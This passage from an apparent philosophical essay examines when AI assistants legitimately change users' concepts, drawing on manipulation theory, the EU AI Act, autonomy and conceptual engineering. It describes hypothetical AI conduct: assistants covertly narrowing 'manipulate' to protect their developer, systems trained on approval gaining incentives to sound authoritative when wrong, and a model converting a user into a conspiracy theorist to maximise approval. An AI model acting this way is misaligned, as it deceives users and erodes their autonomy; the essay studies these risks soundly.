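We also can't require speakers to give every relevant reason, because no answer is complete. Even a nutrition label draws attention to health and away from taste. It is more reasonable to require that speakers choose reasons for their relevance to the question rather than their effect on the listener. The philosopher Michael Klenk bases his account of manipulation on failure to meet this kind of requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons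 to those people.

A speaker doesn't have to be balanced if the listener also hears the other side, as a jury does. The user with the fitness app doesn't hear the other side, so the assistant should mention any consideration it can identify that would probably change the user's mind. This requirement is compatible with the reasons view but makes it harder to apply, because the user can no longer tell whether a revision was legitimate just by checking the argument. They would also need to know how the assistant chose that argument.

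### Manipulation without a manipulator?

With a person, we would ask what they were trying to do. It is less clear what this question means for an AI system. Carroll and colleagues set out four marks that a definition of AI manipulation might use:

- **Incentive:** influencing people in a certain way would increase the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
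- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one definition, the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted as it did.

Each mark has problems. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, and one with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by chance. People might not know how developers trained a system, how it picks its answers, or even that it is running, and it is unclear which of these makes its influence covert. Carroll and colleagues treat influence that people notice as persuasion if they assent to it and as coercion if they don't. That would make the nagging teenager a coercer, which seems too strong. Harm requires a judgment about which changes are bad for people. This is especially difficult when a value concept changes, because a user who has accepted the narrow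 meaning of "manipulate" may no longer think they have lost anything.

Intent raises the hardest problem for language models. A model trained on text that includes novels full of manipulative characters might imitate manipulation without planning anything. Developers also train models on human feedback, rewarding answers that people approve of. Carroll and colleagues point out that this gives a model an incentive to win approval by any means that works, including sounding authoritative when it is wrong. Having this incentive doesn't mean that the model plans to manipulate anyone. One proposed test of intent is whether an action was at least as good as the alternatives according to the system's own goals and picture of the world, which are both hard to identify in a language model.

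Researchers can also test for intent by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence. For example, they could show an assistant the same hidden button in an app from its own developer and in one from a rival. If the assistant used "manipulate" in the narrow sense only when its own developer was accused, that would be some evidence of intent, though not conclusive, since a model that imitates company spokespeople might show the same pattern.

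Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition of manipulation without intent would include accidents, such as a harmful tactic that a system tries once while exploring and never repeats. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. An assistant that misleads people with no objective at all would not count. Klenk's account might still count it as manipulation, because influence can be careless without having a hidden aim. Intent matters a great deal for blame but less for the legitimacy of the user's new concept, because a user who never hears the main objection to a definition is equally badly placed whether or not the omission was deliberate.

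### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans the sale or use of AI systems that deploy subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

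According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025), the ban can cover manipulation that no human intended, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend it. A system can fall under the ban if it has learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. Here the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation, as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harm.

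The Commission's reading of the ban includes elements of each philosophical account. Subliminal techniques bypass reasoning, deceptive techniques are trickery, and the ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, which is closer to pressure. The Commission also draws on consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. A court could therefore object to a selection of statements even if each one is true.

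Still, Article 5 has little bearing on most changes of concept. It concerns decisions that lead to significant harm, and the European Commission says that authorities should interpret it narrowly and that lawful persuasion falls outside it. If the user gives up on a refund because of the assistant's answer, they lose four months of fees. That is probably not significant harm for one person, though the Commission also considers the number of people affected. If the user only stops calling such designs manipulative, without deciding anything differently, the ban doesn't apply.

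### Does a sound argument need a sincere speaker?

In ordinary conversation people assume that a speaker means what they say. Habermas makes this assumption part of his discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone could approve of it as a participant in discussion. On his account, someone who speaks in earnest is claiming that their statement is true, sincere, and appropriate by the norms the speakers share. A listener can challenge any of these claims.

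Monti argues that chatbots can't properly claim that what they say is true, appropriate or sincere. A chatbot has no experience of the world against which to check what it says, no place in the social relationships that make a remark appropriate, and no inner states that could make it sincere. It also can't revise the rules its developers impose, such as a ban on certain words. Monti calls chatbots "linguistic machines", meaning that they perform well in conversation without being full participants in it. If a chatbot convinces a user of something, the two have not reached an understanding together, because the chatbot could not have become convinced in return. Monti thinks better explanations of a chatbot's answers would help, but would not make the exchange reciprocal.

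The point about rules is the weakest part of this argument. A call-centre worker can't rewrite the script either, and a chatbot can at least produce criticisms of a rule. The lack of a shared life with the user is a more serious difference. Even if Monti is right about that, a chatbot's arguments aren't necessarily defective. A valid proof remains valid even if its author doesn't believe it, and students learn from teachers who argue for positions they reject. If an assistant offers the example of a man who sulks until his sister lends him money, the user can decide whether that is manipulation without knowing anything about the assistant.

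Other parts of an argument are harder to check. When an assistant says that most people use "manipulate" only for lies, the user has to trust the claim. The user needs a reliable source more than a sincere one, because people can sincerely misreport how others use a word. We have good grounds for trusting a thermometer even though it isn't sincere, and an assistant with a record of describing usage accurately could earn similar trust.

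Sincerity matters more to which reasons a speaker gives. We usually expect a sincere friend to mention a serious objection if they know of one. Monti notes that the values a chatbot expresses can vary erratically with the context, and that developers and expert users can set them. A user therefore has less reason to expect a chatbot to mention such an objection. The user can ask it for the best case against its definition, and a capable assistant may give a better answer than most sincere people would. But a user who has taken the definition as a correction is unlikely to ask.

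## Legitimacy as self-direction and reflective endorsement

People can change without hearing an argument, as when someone comes to love jazz by listening to it, and nothing seems wrong with that. Those who put self-direction first can explain why. They judge a change by whether the person steered it and would stand by it, whatever mixture of reasons, habit and experience produced it.

### Three people who come to love jazz

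Nora Ammann defends a view of this kind in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that people's values change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to cause or prevent both. In her view, whether a change is legitimate depends on the process by which it happens. She compares this to the legitimacy of political institutions, which depends on their procedures rather than on whether each decision is good.

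Her examples are three people who end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert with a jazz-loving friend but has an inkling that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. Finley has no particular view of jazz but becomes obsessed with it after a few weeks of videos suggested by a recommender system, the software that picks what a video site shows next.

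All three end up with the same value, so if Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, the difference must lie in how each came about. Ammann's test is how far the person determined the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time. The cult took that power away from Elsa, even if she went to the first meetings freely. Finley falls in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to change, the company runs the system to make money, and such systems can make people watch compulsively. Ammann offers her test as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

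Being able to reverse a change in values can't be strictly necessary for the change to be legitimate. Having a child changes what most people care about, and parents can't undo it, but that doesn't make their new values illegitimate. The ability to correct a change matters more when someone else is directing it, as the cult was and the recommender's owners partly were.

### From values to concepts

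Ammann's three cases have counterparts in which a concept changes. One person suspects that their idea of manipulation is too crude, because some adverts bother them despite containing no false claims. They ask an assistant for hard cases, test definitions against those cases for a few weeks and keep the one that works best. Another person relies on a chatbot for company, and its replies turn cold whenever they call anyone manipulative, until they use the word only for lies. The user with the fitness app is more like Finley. They asked whether the app had manipulated them and came away with a narrower concept they hadn't sought.

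Self-determination doesn't require working out every concept for oneself. Burge's patient gave up his view of "arthritis" as soon as his doctor corrected him, and that seems legitimate. He wanted to use the word as doctors do and could have asked another doctor, so he was still directing his own use of the word when he deferred. The app user may also want to use "manipulate" as other people do. If so, an assistant that misreports how people use the word undermines that aim.

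*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes philosophical inquiry in the Socratic tradition as the only general model so far for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. Rhetoric, by contrast, aims to convince an audience for some purpose. The Socratic model suits conceptual revision well, since Socrates asked people what courage was and tested their answers against cases. But "only" seems too strong, because Daniel changed by listening to music. And a questioner who chooses every case can lead someone to a definition as surely as a speaker who argues for it.

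*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, makes a similar distinction. Its criteria for distorted value judgments exclude cases where the AI helped someone articulate values they already held or corrected a factual mistake underlying a value. They also exclude cases where the user considered the AI's perspective but reached their own conclusions. For concepts, the corresponding question is whether the assistant helped the user spell out what they already meant by "manipulate" or replaced that meaning with another.

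### Proleptic reasons

Daniel can't yet appreciate jazz, so it is unclear how its value could be his reason for listening. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people in his position act on a proleptic reason, which rests on a partial grasp of a value they hope to grasp better later. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a music appreciation student who has to work to stay awake in class and treats her boredom as a defect in her own appreciation. Callard thinks the student can be rational even though she knows her present reasons aren't quite the right ones.

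This helps answer whether people should assess a new concept by their old concept or by the new one, a question the reasons view left open. Suppose a woman hears her colleagues call a website's design a "dark pattern". She can tell that they are noticing something she can't yet put into words, and she starts looking for examples. She already suspects that her old concepts are inadequate, and she doesn't yet have the new one to judge by.

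But an inkling is not enough for legitimacy. Elsa may have joined the cult because she sensed something valuable in it. An assistant could also exploit a user's inkling by saying, "Keep working with this definition and you'll come to see why it's right." That appeals to a proleptic reason, which the user can't fully check until they have changed. The music student has some protection because she can drop the class and can ask people outside it what they think of the music.

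### Approving of one's own attitudes

Daniel also approves of the person he is becoming. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this kind of approval central to free will in 1971. People have desires about their own desires. An addict, for example, may want a drug but also want not to act on that desire. According to Pomona College course notes, Frankfurt thinks this addict's will isn't free because it isn't the will he wants to have. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

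People can have the same sort of attitude to their concepts. Someone who grew up sorting people into "respectable" and "common" may still do it automatically while wishing they didn't. They have the concept but don't endorse it, and they might welcome help getting rid of it.

If approval is a person's own only when they approve of it at a higher level, that higher approval needs approval in turn, and the sequence never ends. Frankfurt stops it, as the philosopher Greenspan explains, by requiring a wholehearted commitment. But cult members are often wholehearted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) records the objection that manipulation or oppression can taint people's reflection as much as the desires they are reflecting on.

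The philosopher John Christman therefore starts from accounts like Frankfurt's and adds a condition about how the person acquired their beliefs and desires (Quante 2012, *Autonomous by default*). Christman requires that the person would not be alienated from an attitude if they reflected on how it arose, which roughly means that they would not feel it to be foreign and want to disown it. This demands less than approval, since a shy man may not approve of his shyness but still see it as his own.

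*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives a reason to care about how a person's preferences arose. Someone may consent to an arrangement because of altruistic preferences that are genuine and would be admirable if they had arisen in another way. If something still weakens that consent, it must be the way the preferences arose. Outside influence alone can't be the problem, since it partly shapes everyone's preferences.

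Christman's test, like Ammann's, does not depend on the content of the attitude. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons* discusses a military code of honour that demands unconditional obedience. Some philosophers would deny that a soldier who lives by such a code is autonomous, even if he affirms it after long reflection on his life. Christman wouldn't deny the soldier's autonomy merely because the code demands such obedience.

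### When a change brings its own approval

A person who looks back on a change judges it after being changed by it. A process that instils a concept can also instil approval of that concept, which makes endorsement circular as a test of legitimacy. In a toy example, a person scores life without a certain change and life with it, once before the change and once after.

| | Life without the change | Life with the change |
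|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 10 | 4 |
| Later self | 3 | 9 |

The earlier self prefers to stay the same by six points, and the later self prefers the change by six points, so each endorses its own state. Adding the scores doesn't help, because each life totals 13. A higher total for one life would not settle the matter either, since the two selves may use the scale differently. If the change also made the person more excitable, so that the later scores doubled from 3 and 9 to 6 and 18, life with the change would total 22 and life without it 16. A manipulator could therefore make the changed life score higher just by instilling stronger feelings.

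Suppose someone moves from a wide concept of manipulation to a narrow one. Their earlier self gives a low score to a life of falling for hidden buttons without recognising the trick. Their later self sees no trick in hidden buttons and gives the low score to a life full of groundless grievances.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the same point formally. Developers usually train AI systems to maximise a single fixed reward function, which assigns scores that stand in for what people want. Carroll and colleagues instead give a person in each cognitive state θ a separate reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, and let the AI's actions change θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way for the AI to behave has the highest expected total score under every R<sub>θ</sub> the person could come to have. The toy example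 is ambiguous in this sense because avoiding the change scores best under the earlier self's reward function, while making the change scores best under the later self's.

In their example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob never wants to see them as he is now, but he would always want to see them once converted. A system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, because the original Bob disapproves. It gains 100 points each time after that, because the converted Bob approves, so over three or more steps it does best by converting him. A system that maximises the satisfaction of Bob's initial preferences would protect him from this. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, that system would keep him one and pull him back whenever he began to doubt.

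The scores alone can't show whether a change was legitimate. We might dismiss the converted Bob's approval, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics also fits a story in which the influence looks desirable. For instance, Bob might hate exercise but be glad afterwards if the system got him to take it up.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule: an AI may influence someone only if every self the person could become would rate the AI's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. In the toy example, the earlier self would veto the change. But a veto from one self or another will often leave inaction as the only option. A therapy chatbot, for example, might have to leave a patient's unhealthy patterns of thought alone because the patient currently endorses them.

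### Approval before, after, or with better information

One way to break the tie is to decide in advance whose approval counts. Approval given before a change can't be a product of that change. But Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. His earlier approval hardly entitles the assistant to keep him at it. Requiring approval beforehand would also rule out some good changes, since a bigot might never agree to the conversation that would change his mind.

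Approval afterwards has the opposite problem, because the change itself may produce it. Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends and relatives have all done it and say it is wonderful. Their testimony is weak evidence if becoming a vampire makes anyone glad to be one. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that people facing a life-changing decision might be happy whichever way they choose, so their later judgment may not favour either option. A study that looks for users' regret about values they took from an AI could similarly miss the users the AI changed most thoroughly, because they may be the least likely to express any.

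Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, define reflective endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of the period in question, so their definition is open to the same problem. But they would also limit how far and how fast an AI system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as a human tutor in education. When it is unclear what a person wants, they would have the system preserve that person's options. They admit that a limit on influence can be a mistake when the person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

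We might instead ask whether a hypothetical self who knows all the relevant facts and reasons well would approve of the new concept. The drug in the office coffee is a counterexample, because it would be objectionable even if fully informed employees approved of the concept it gave them. Ammann accepts a similar result for values. By her standard, pressing a button that turned everyone in the world against war would be illegitimate unless they had some way to back out.

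There may also be more than one informed self. The two selves in the toy example could know all the same facts and still keep their scores, because they disagree about what matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this point about values that change through drift, choice or transformation. Unlike learning, these changes don't make a person's values better informed.

### Knowing the process and being able to leave

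A better reply to the circularity problem is to count a person's approval of a change only if they would still approve after learning how it came about and can still reverse it. This combines Christman's concern with history and Ammann's concern with control.

Knowledge of the process helps because people care about how they change as well as what they become. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls such concerns "preference-change preferences". The two selves in the toy example disagree about which life is better, but both may hate the idea of someone drugging them. In that case, if a drug caused the change, the later self's approval of it would fail the test, even though that self scores its new life at 9.

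In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, the philosopher Ben Colburn argues that an influence undermines autonomy if it works only while the person is unaware of it. The fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and he could hardly go on thinking so once he realised why he thought it. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Ignorance of an influence does seem harmless by itself. A woman might love the sea because of a childhood holiday she has forgotten, and be delighted to find out. Unlike the fox's opinion of the grapes, her love of the sea would survive the discovery.

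Leaving a concept is harder to define than leaving a cult, because the app user can't simply forget the narrow meaning of "manipulate". They can still leave it if they understand the wider meaning, can apply it to the hidden button, and know people who use it. Suppose the assistant later explains that it chose the narrow meaning and that many people use a wider one. If the user thinks this over, talks to their sister and still prefers the narrow meaning, their approval should carry some weight, though explaining an influence doesn't always undo it. Their earlier approval should carry little weight if they feel tricked after hearing the explanation.

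*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the requirements for endorsement, reversibility and openness to challenge should become stronger as an AI gains power over how people's preferences form. An assistant that someone consults every day about their relationships should therefore meet a higher standard than one that answers a single question about chili.

A sufficiently thorough process can still instil approval of itself. If Elsa's cult teaches her that the drugs are loving discipline, she could hear every detail of the process and approve. Being able to leave is then more useful than knowing the details. If she spends several months away from the cult, among people who don't share its teaching, and still approves, we have some reason to trust her approval. This evidence is limited, because she leaves with some of what the cult taught her. An ordinary upbringing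 raises a milder version of the same difficulty, since nobody chooses their first concepts or can set all of them aside at once.

People may also lack the knowledge that the test requires. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that even a record of someone's choices over time often doesn't reveal why their moral preferences changed. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the worry that this kind of reflection takes more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Someone who has talked to an assistant every day for a year may not know which conversations narrowed their concept of manipulation, or that any did. They could still apply the wider concept to the hidden button again, if they remember that concept or know someone who uses it.

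## Legitimacy as improvement of the concept

A user who can't work out how an assistant changed their concept of manipulation can still ask whether the new concept is any good. On another view, a revision is legitimate if it gives people a better concept, and how they came to hold it matters only so far as it affects the result.

A good process can't guarantee a good concept. Suppose a user thinks hard about "manipulate", hears the main objections, knows how the assistant influenced them, and still settles on a meaning that covers only lies. If someone then loses four months of fees because a button was hidden, the user will tell them that nobody manipulated them. The revision has gone wrong, even though the user weighed reasons and endorsed it. People also acquire many of their best concepts without much deliberation. A child learns what "cruel" means largely from how adults react when he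 pulls the cat's tail, and nobody thinks he should give up the concept because he never weighed the reasons for it.

The drug in the office coffee looks like a counterexample, since it improved everyone's concept of harassment and was still objectionable. A defender of this view can reply that the employer wronged the staff by drugging them, and would have wronged them even if the drug had been a vitamin. It doesn't follow that the staff should go back to their old concept, because the way they acquired the new one doesn't make it a worse concept. This reply explains why a bad origin is not always a reason to give up a concept, but it doesn't show that anyone may improve people's concepts without consulting them.

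### What a concept is for

The conflicts among Carnap's requirements showed that a concept is better only for some purpose. In *Gender and Race*, Haslanger (2000) points out that someone who asks "What is knowledge?" might want to know what our concept of knowledge is, what kind of thing our talk about knowledge picks out, or why we have such a concept and which concept would serve that purpose best. Philosophers now call this last kind of inquiry ameliorative.

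The philosopher Jennifer Nado makes an argument of this kind about knowledge. In everyday life, a man knows that his neighbour is at home if he sees her through the window. Researchers who test a drug have to do more, such as keeping both patients and doctors from finding out who received it. Nado argues that professional inquirers must meet higher standards than knowing requires, which is a reason to judge their results by a stricter concept than knowledge. The everyday concept would stay the same, because ordinary questions don't need such strict methods. The aim is to reduce error and bias in work that other people rely on. Few people would dispute that aim, so the main question is whether the stricter concept serves it.

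### Three positions on "woman"

Haslanger's own project has a more contested purpose. She wants concepts of gender and race that are effective tools against injustice, and in particular ones that help to identify and explain lasting inequalities between males and females. She therefore defines a woman by social position. On her definition, someone is a woman if three things are true:

- People regularly perceive or imagine her to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
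- In her society's dominant ideology, those features mark her as someone who ought to occupy positions that are in fact subordinate.
- This plays a part in her actually being subordinate in some respect, such as economically or legally.

The definition covers women with very different lives, such as a Brazilian woman of the 1890s and an American woman of the 1990s. A rich executive still counts if people's assumptions about her sex hold her back in some respect. But a female whom nobody subordinated in this way would not be a woman, and Haslanger accepts this. She thinks feminism should aim for a world with no women, though there would still be females. She sets two conditions for giving an everyday word a new meaning. The word should keep its central functions, for instance by helping to explain the things people already used it to describe. The change must also be politically acceptable,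 which depends on its goals, its effects and the values behind it.

Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and Inclusion*, accepts the method but argues that Haslanger's definition fails by feminist standards because it leaves out many trans women. The definition excludes trans women whom other people see as men, including those who live openly as women but are regarded as pretending. It includes a trans woman if people accept her as a woman because they think she has female bodily features, and subordinate her on that basis. But it excludes a trans woman whose friends accept her whatever her body is like, even if she suffers some subordination because people see her as a woman, since beliefs about her body play no part in how they treat her.

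Jenkins proposes two concepts of woman, one for gender as a social class that others impose and one for gender as a lived identity, and thinks feminists need both equally. She starts from the premise that trans women are women, and argues that adopting Haslanger's definition would worsen their marginalisation within feminism. Kirkland (2019), in *Feminist Aims and a Trans-Inclusive Definition of "Woman"*, objects that Jenkins does not explain why leaving trans women out conflicts with the feminist aims of Haslanger's account.

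Byrne (2020), in *Are women adult human females?*, argues that the category of woman people already have is a biological one, that of adult human females. He finds his most compelling evidence in the words for other animals. English has "doe", "sow", "hen" and "mare" for adult females, and he thinks it would be astounding if it had no such word for our own species. His account also fits stories in which men and women swap roles, such as a 2010 French short film where fathers push the prams and women harass them in the street. Viewers still take the fathers to be men. Byrne grants that being a woman matters enormously in social life, but replies that a biological category can have great social significance.

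Byrne sees no conflict between this and Haslanger's original proposal, because he describes an existing category and she proposes a new meaning. (She later suggested that her definitions might reveal what the words already mean, which he would dispute.) So those who want to keep the biological definition also need to argue that it is worth keeping. The philosopher Kathleen Stock offers one such argument in *Material Girls* (2021), saying that people need to be able to talk about sex in medicine and sport, and to describe sexual orientation.

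Each position has critics. Heartsilver (2021), in *Deflating Byrne's "Are Women Adult Human Females?"*, argues that Byrne's arguments give no reason to doubt that trans women are women. Dembroff, in *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*, also disputes Byrne's assumptions and method. On the other side, Bogardus argues that revisionary accounts of "woman", including Jenkins's, have internal problems. Byrne's examples are good evidence about what Carnap called similarity, since they show how far a new concept would depart from the old one, but they can't show which concept people should want, which is what Haslanger and Jenkins are asking.

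### Sexual harassment and rape within marriage

The improvement view owes much of its appeal to past changes that almost everyone now counts as moral progress. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) recounts how "sexual harassment" got its name. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after a professor repeatedly groped her, and officials denied her unemployment benefits because she had left for "personal reasons". In 1975, a group of women who had taken up her case chose the term while planning a public meeting, because they needed a name for what had happened to her and to many of them.

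The women's testimony was evidence that this treatment was common and followed a pattern, but it didn't show what kind of wrong the treatment was. In the same year a federal court in Arizona dismissed two women's claim, treating their supervisor's advances as a personal quirk. The lawyer Catharine MacKinnon made the fullest argument in 1979. She argued that sexual harassment was sex discrimination because it happened to women as women and kept them in a worse position at work. Protest got people to listen and gave women who had thought they were alone a word for it. The law then gave employers a reason to adopt the concept. Federal guidelines defined sexual harassment in 1980, and the US Supreme Court accepted in 1986 that a hostile working environment could amount to discrimination.

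The case of rape within marriage is different because the word "rape" already existed. English law had long followed the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who wrote that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife because by marrying him she had given consent she could not take back. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, count the activists who opposed this view in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as conceptual engineers. The activists' argument relied on what most people already accepted, that rape is wrong because the victim doesn't consent, which is just as true when the rapist is her husband.

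Evidence had a smaller part here, though it made the problem harder to dismiss as rare. The sociologist Diana Russell surveyed women in San Francisco and reported in 1982 that about one in seven of those who had married described a rape or attempted rape by a husband. Campaigners pressed legislatures and courts to act. In 1991 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld a man's conviction for attempting to rape his wife, and by 1993 every US state treated rape within marriage as a crime in at least some circumstances. The British judges said they were removing a legal fiction rather than creating a new offence. They may have been right, in which case the concept stayed the same and people changed their beliefs about which acts were rape. But many people had classified these acts differently before, and had drawn different conclusions about what a wife could complain of.

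Neither change would have been illegitimate just because some people never accepted the argument. A husband who still thought in 1991 that marriage settled the question of consent had not endorsed the new concept, but his view hardly counts against it, which supports the improvement view. Judging a revised value concept is usually circular, but less so here, because much of the case for these changes rests on things that people also recognised under the old concepts, such as fear, injury and a woman's refusal.

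### Testing a concept by its function

In *Conceptual engineering*, Thomasson (2021) offers a general way to assess such changes. She treats words as cultural artefacts that have functions, as tools do. She asks what job a word or concept does, or should do, and whether it does that job. She distinguishes four situations that call for revision, each with its own measure of success.

| Why people revise the concept | Example | The revision succeeds if |
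|---|---|---|
| It leads to paradoxes or puzzles | "Truth", which gives rise to logical paradoxes | it resolves or removes them |
| It fails at a job people need it to do | "Death", which must be more precise now that machines can keep patients breathing | it does that job |
| It does a job it shouldn't do | Racial slurs, which encourage contempt | it breaks the harmful pattern of thought and behaviour |
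| People have a new job for a concept | "Homophobia" | it does the new job |

"Sexual harassment" gave people a concept that served a new purpose. The marital exemption made the concept of rape fail at an existing purpose, condemning sex without consent. The test also counts against the assistant's narrow meaning of "manipulate", because people can no longer use the word in that sense to warn others about hidden buttons.

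A concept can also serve a bad purpose effectively. In *Amelioration vs. Perversion* (2020), the philosopher Teresa Marques warns that people can use conceptual revision to pervert meanings as well as to improve them, and that a project's declared good intentions don't prevent this. The Justice Department's 2002 definition of torture is a plausible example. If its purpose was to let interrogators waterboard prisoners while the government kept saying that it banned torture, the definition served that purpose very well. The philologist Victor Klemperer, who kept a diary in Nazi Germany, recorded a different kind of case, in which propagandists turned "fanatical" into a word of praise.

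Thomasson's test can condemn these changes, because she allows that a concept may serve a function we shouldn't endorse, but the verdict then depends mostly on our moral judgment of that function. It helps to ask what people who relied on the old concept can no longer do. The 2002 definition took away a complaint that the ban had given prisoners, and the narrow meaning of "manipulate" does something similar to the app user, on a much smaller scale. But ending the marital exemption also took away a husband's defence against a charge of rape, so we still have to judge whether what people lost deserved protection.

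### Who judges the purpose?

Haslanger writes that concepts should serve our "legitimate" purposes, and Jenkins notes that groups with different aims could improve the same concept in different ways. In the dispute over "woman", for example, Haslanger's definition works well for explaining subordination, Jenkins's pair of concepts also respects how trans women identify, and Byrne's definition works well for tracking sex. The choice of whom to start from also matters. Jenkins's *Toward an account of gender identity* begins with how trans rights movements seek to use that concept, and someone who began with the needs of hospital statisticians might design a different one.

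People can reduce the conflict by using several concepts, as Jenkins suggests, so that a doctor and a campaigner could each answer their own questions. But laws and sports rules often depend on a single word, as the ban on torture does. Having several concepts doesn't settle which one that word should express, and reasonable people may continue to disagree about it.

The improvement view gives a clear verdict when a concept fails by its own defenders' standards, as the 2002 definition did if its real purpose was to state what the law prohibited. It also gives one when few people would openly defend the concept's purpose. When people disagree about the purposes themselves, it can still show that a concept is better for one purpose and worse for another, but that gives someone who rejects the purpose little reason to accept the revision. An assistant that recommends a concept as better should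 therefore say what it is better for.

### What AI can contribute

People can do some of the work of improving a concept before they agree on a purpose. They can map how they use a word now. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (Haket and Daniels, 2025) did this for "planet", using an old language model, BERT, to group uses of the word by context. People can also check what a proposed definition would include. *Conceptual engineering using large language models* (Allen, 2023) tested this with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The paper used three definitions of "planet", including the one the IAU adopted, and three of "woman": the Oxford English Dictionary's, Haslanger's, and one based on how people identify. For each concept, Allen gave GPT-4 short Wikipedia descriptions of 100 people or objects, half of which Wikidata placed in the category. The model generated a justification and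 then a verdict on whether the definition applied.

For every definition, the model's answers differed from Wikidata's in two to four cases per hundred. There were 18 disagreements across both concepts, and Allen judged that Wikidata was wrong in 12 of them. The model's justifications could also expose a flaw in a definition. GPT-4's justification for rejecting one distant object cited the IAU's requirement that a planet orbit the Sun, which rules out planets of other stars.

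The results for "woman" are less reassuring than they look. Haslanger's definition requires subordination, which a short Wikipedia biography seldom mentions, yet GPT-4 applied the definition to 48 of the 50 people whom Wikidata listed as female or as trans women. It probably relied on ordinary usage or background assumptions. One of the two it left out was Waltraud Klasnic, a former governor of Styria, because the description gave no information about her body or whether she was subordinated. Allen counts this as an error, and GPT-4 did misread part of the definition, but withholding judgment was reasonable on Haslanger's account. Wikidata's categories also presuppose one side of the dispute between Jenkins and Byrne. Agreement with them shows how closely a definition matches an existing way of sorting people, not whether the definition is an improvement.

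*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, including lying, consent and friendship. One copy of a model looked for a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. In the longest runs, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, with much of the extra length coming from lists of special cases, but their accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 percent to 9 percent.

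These figures rely on the judgment of another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was more lenient than human raters. On a sample of 60 counterexamples, it accepted 60 percent, while five people, most of them trained in philosophy, accepted 32 percent on average. Opus and all five raters agreed that a miserable professional poker player refutes the definition of a game as something people do for fun. But Opus also accepted children's make-believe as a game without fixed rules, which four of the five raters rejected. Newer models may do better, and Drucker and Mahowald didn't test people on the same task. For now, the results suggest using a model to generate the first few objections to a definition and leaving a person to decide which ones matter. A model that tests "manipulate" only against ordinary usage will also overlook what the concept is for.

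People who disagree about conclusions might still agree on which arguments are good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is based on this idea. Its dataset contains 951 criticisms of philosophical and political positions, which six people rated for qualities such as clarity, correctness and how much they damaged the position. The raters discussed a test set of 52 criticisms at length, after which only three large disagreements remained. They largely agreed about the strength of one criticism even though they held opposite views of its conclusion. The raters were few and included the dataset's makers, so people with less in common might agree less.

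Among models from 2025 and earlier, GPT-5 came closest to the human ratings. It scored 0.080 on a measure of how badly a model misranked criticisms of the same position, where zero is perfect and random guessing scored 0.173. On another measure, its ratings differed from the main rater's more than other experts' ratings did. Letting models reason longer before answering made no consistent difference.

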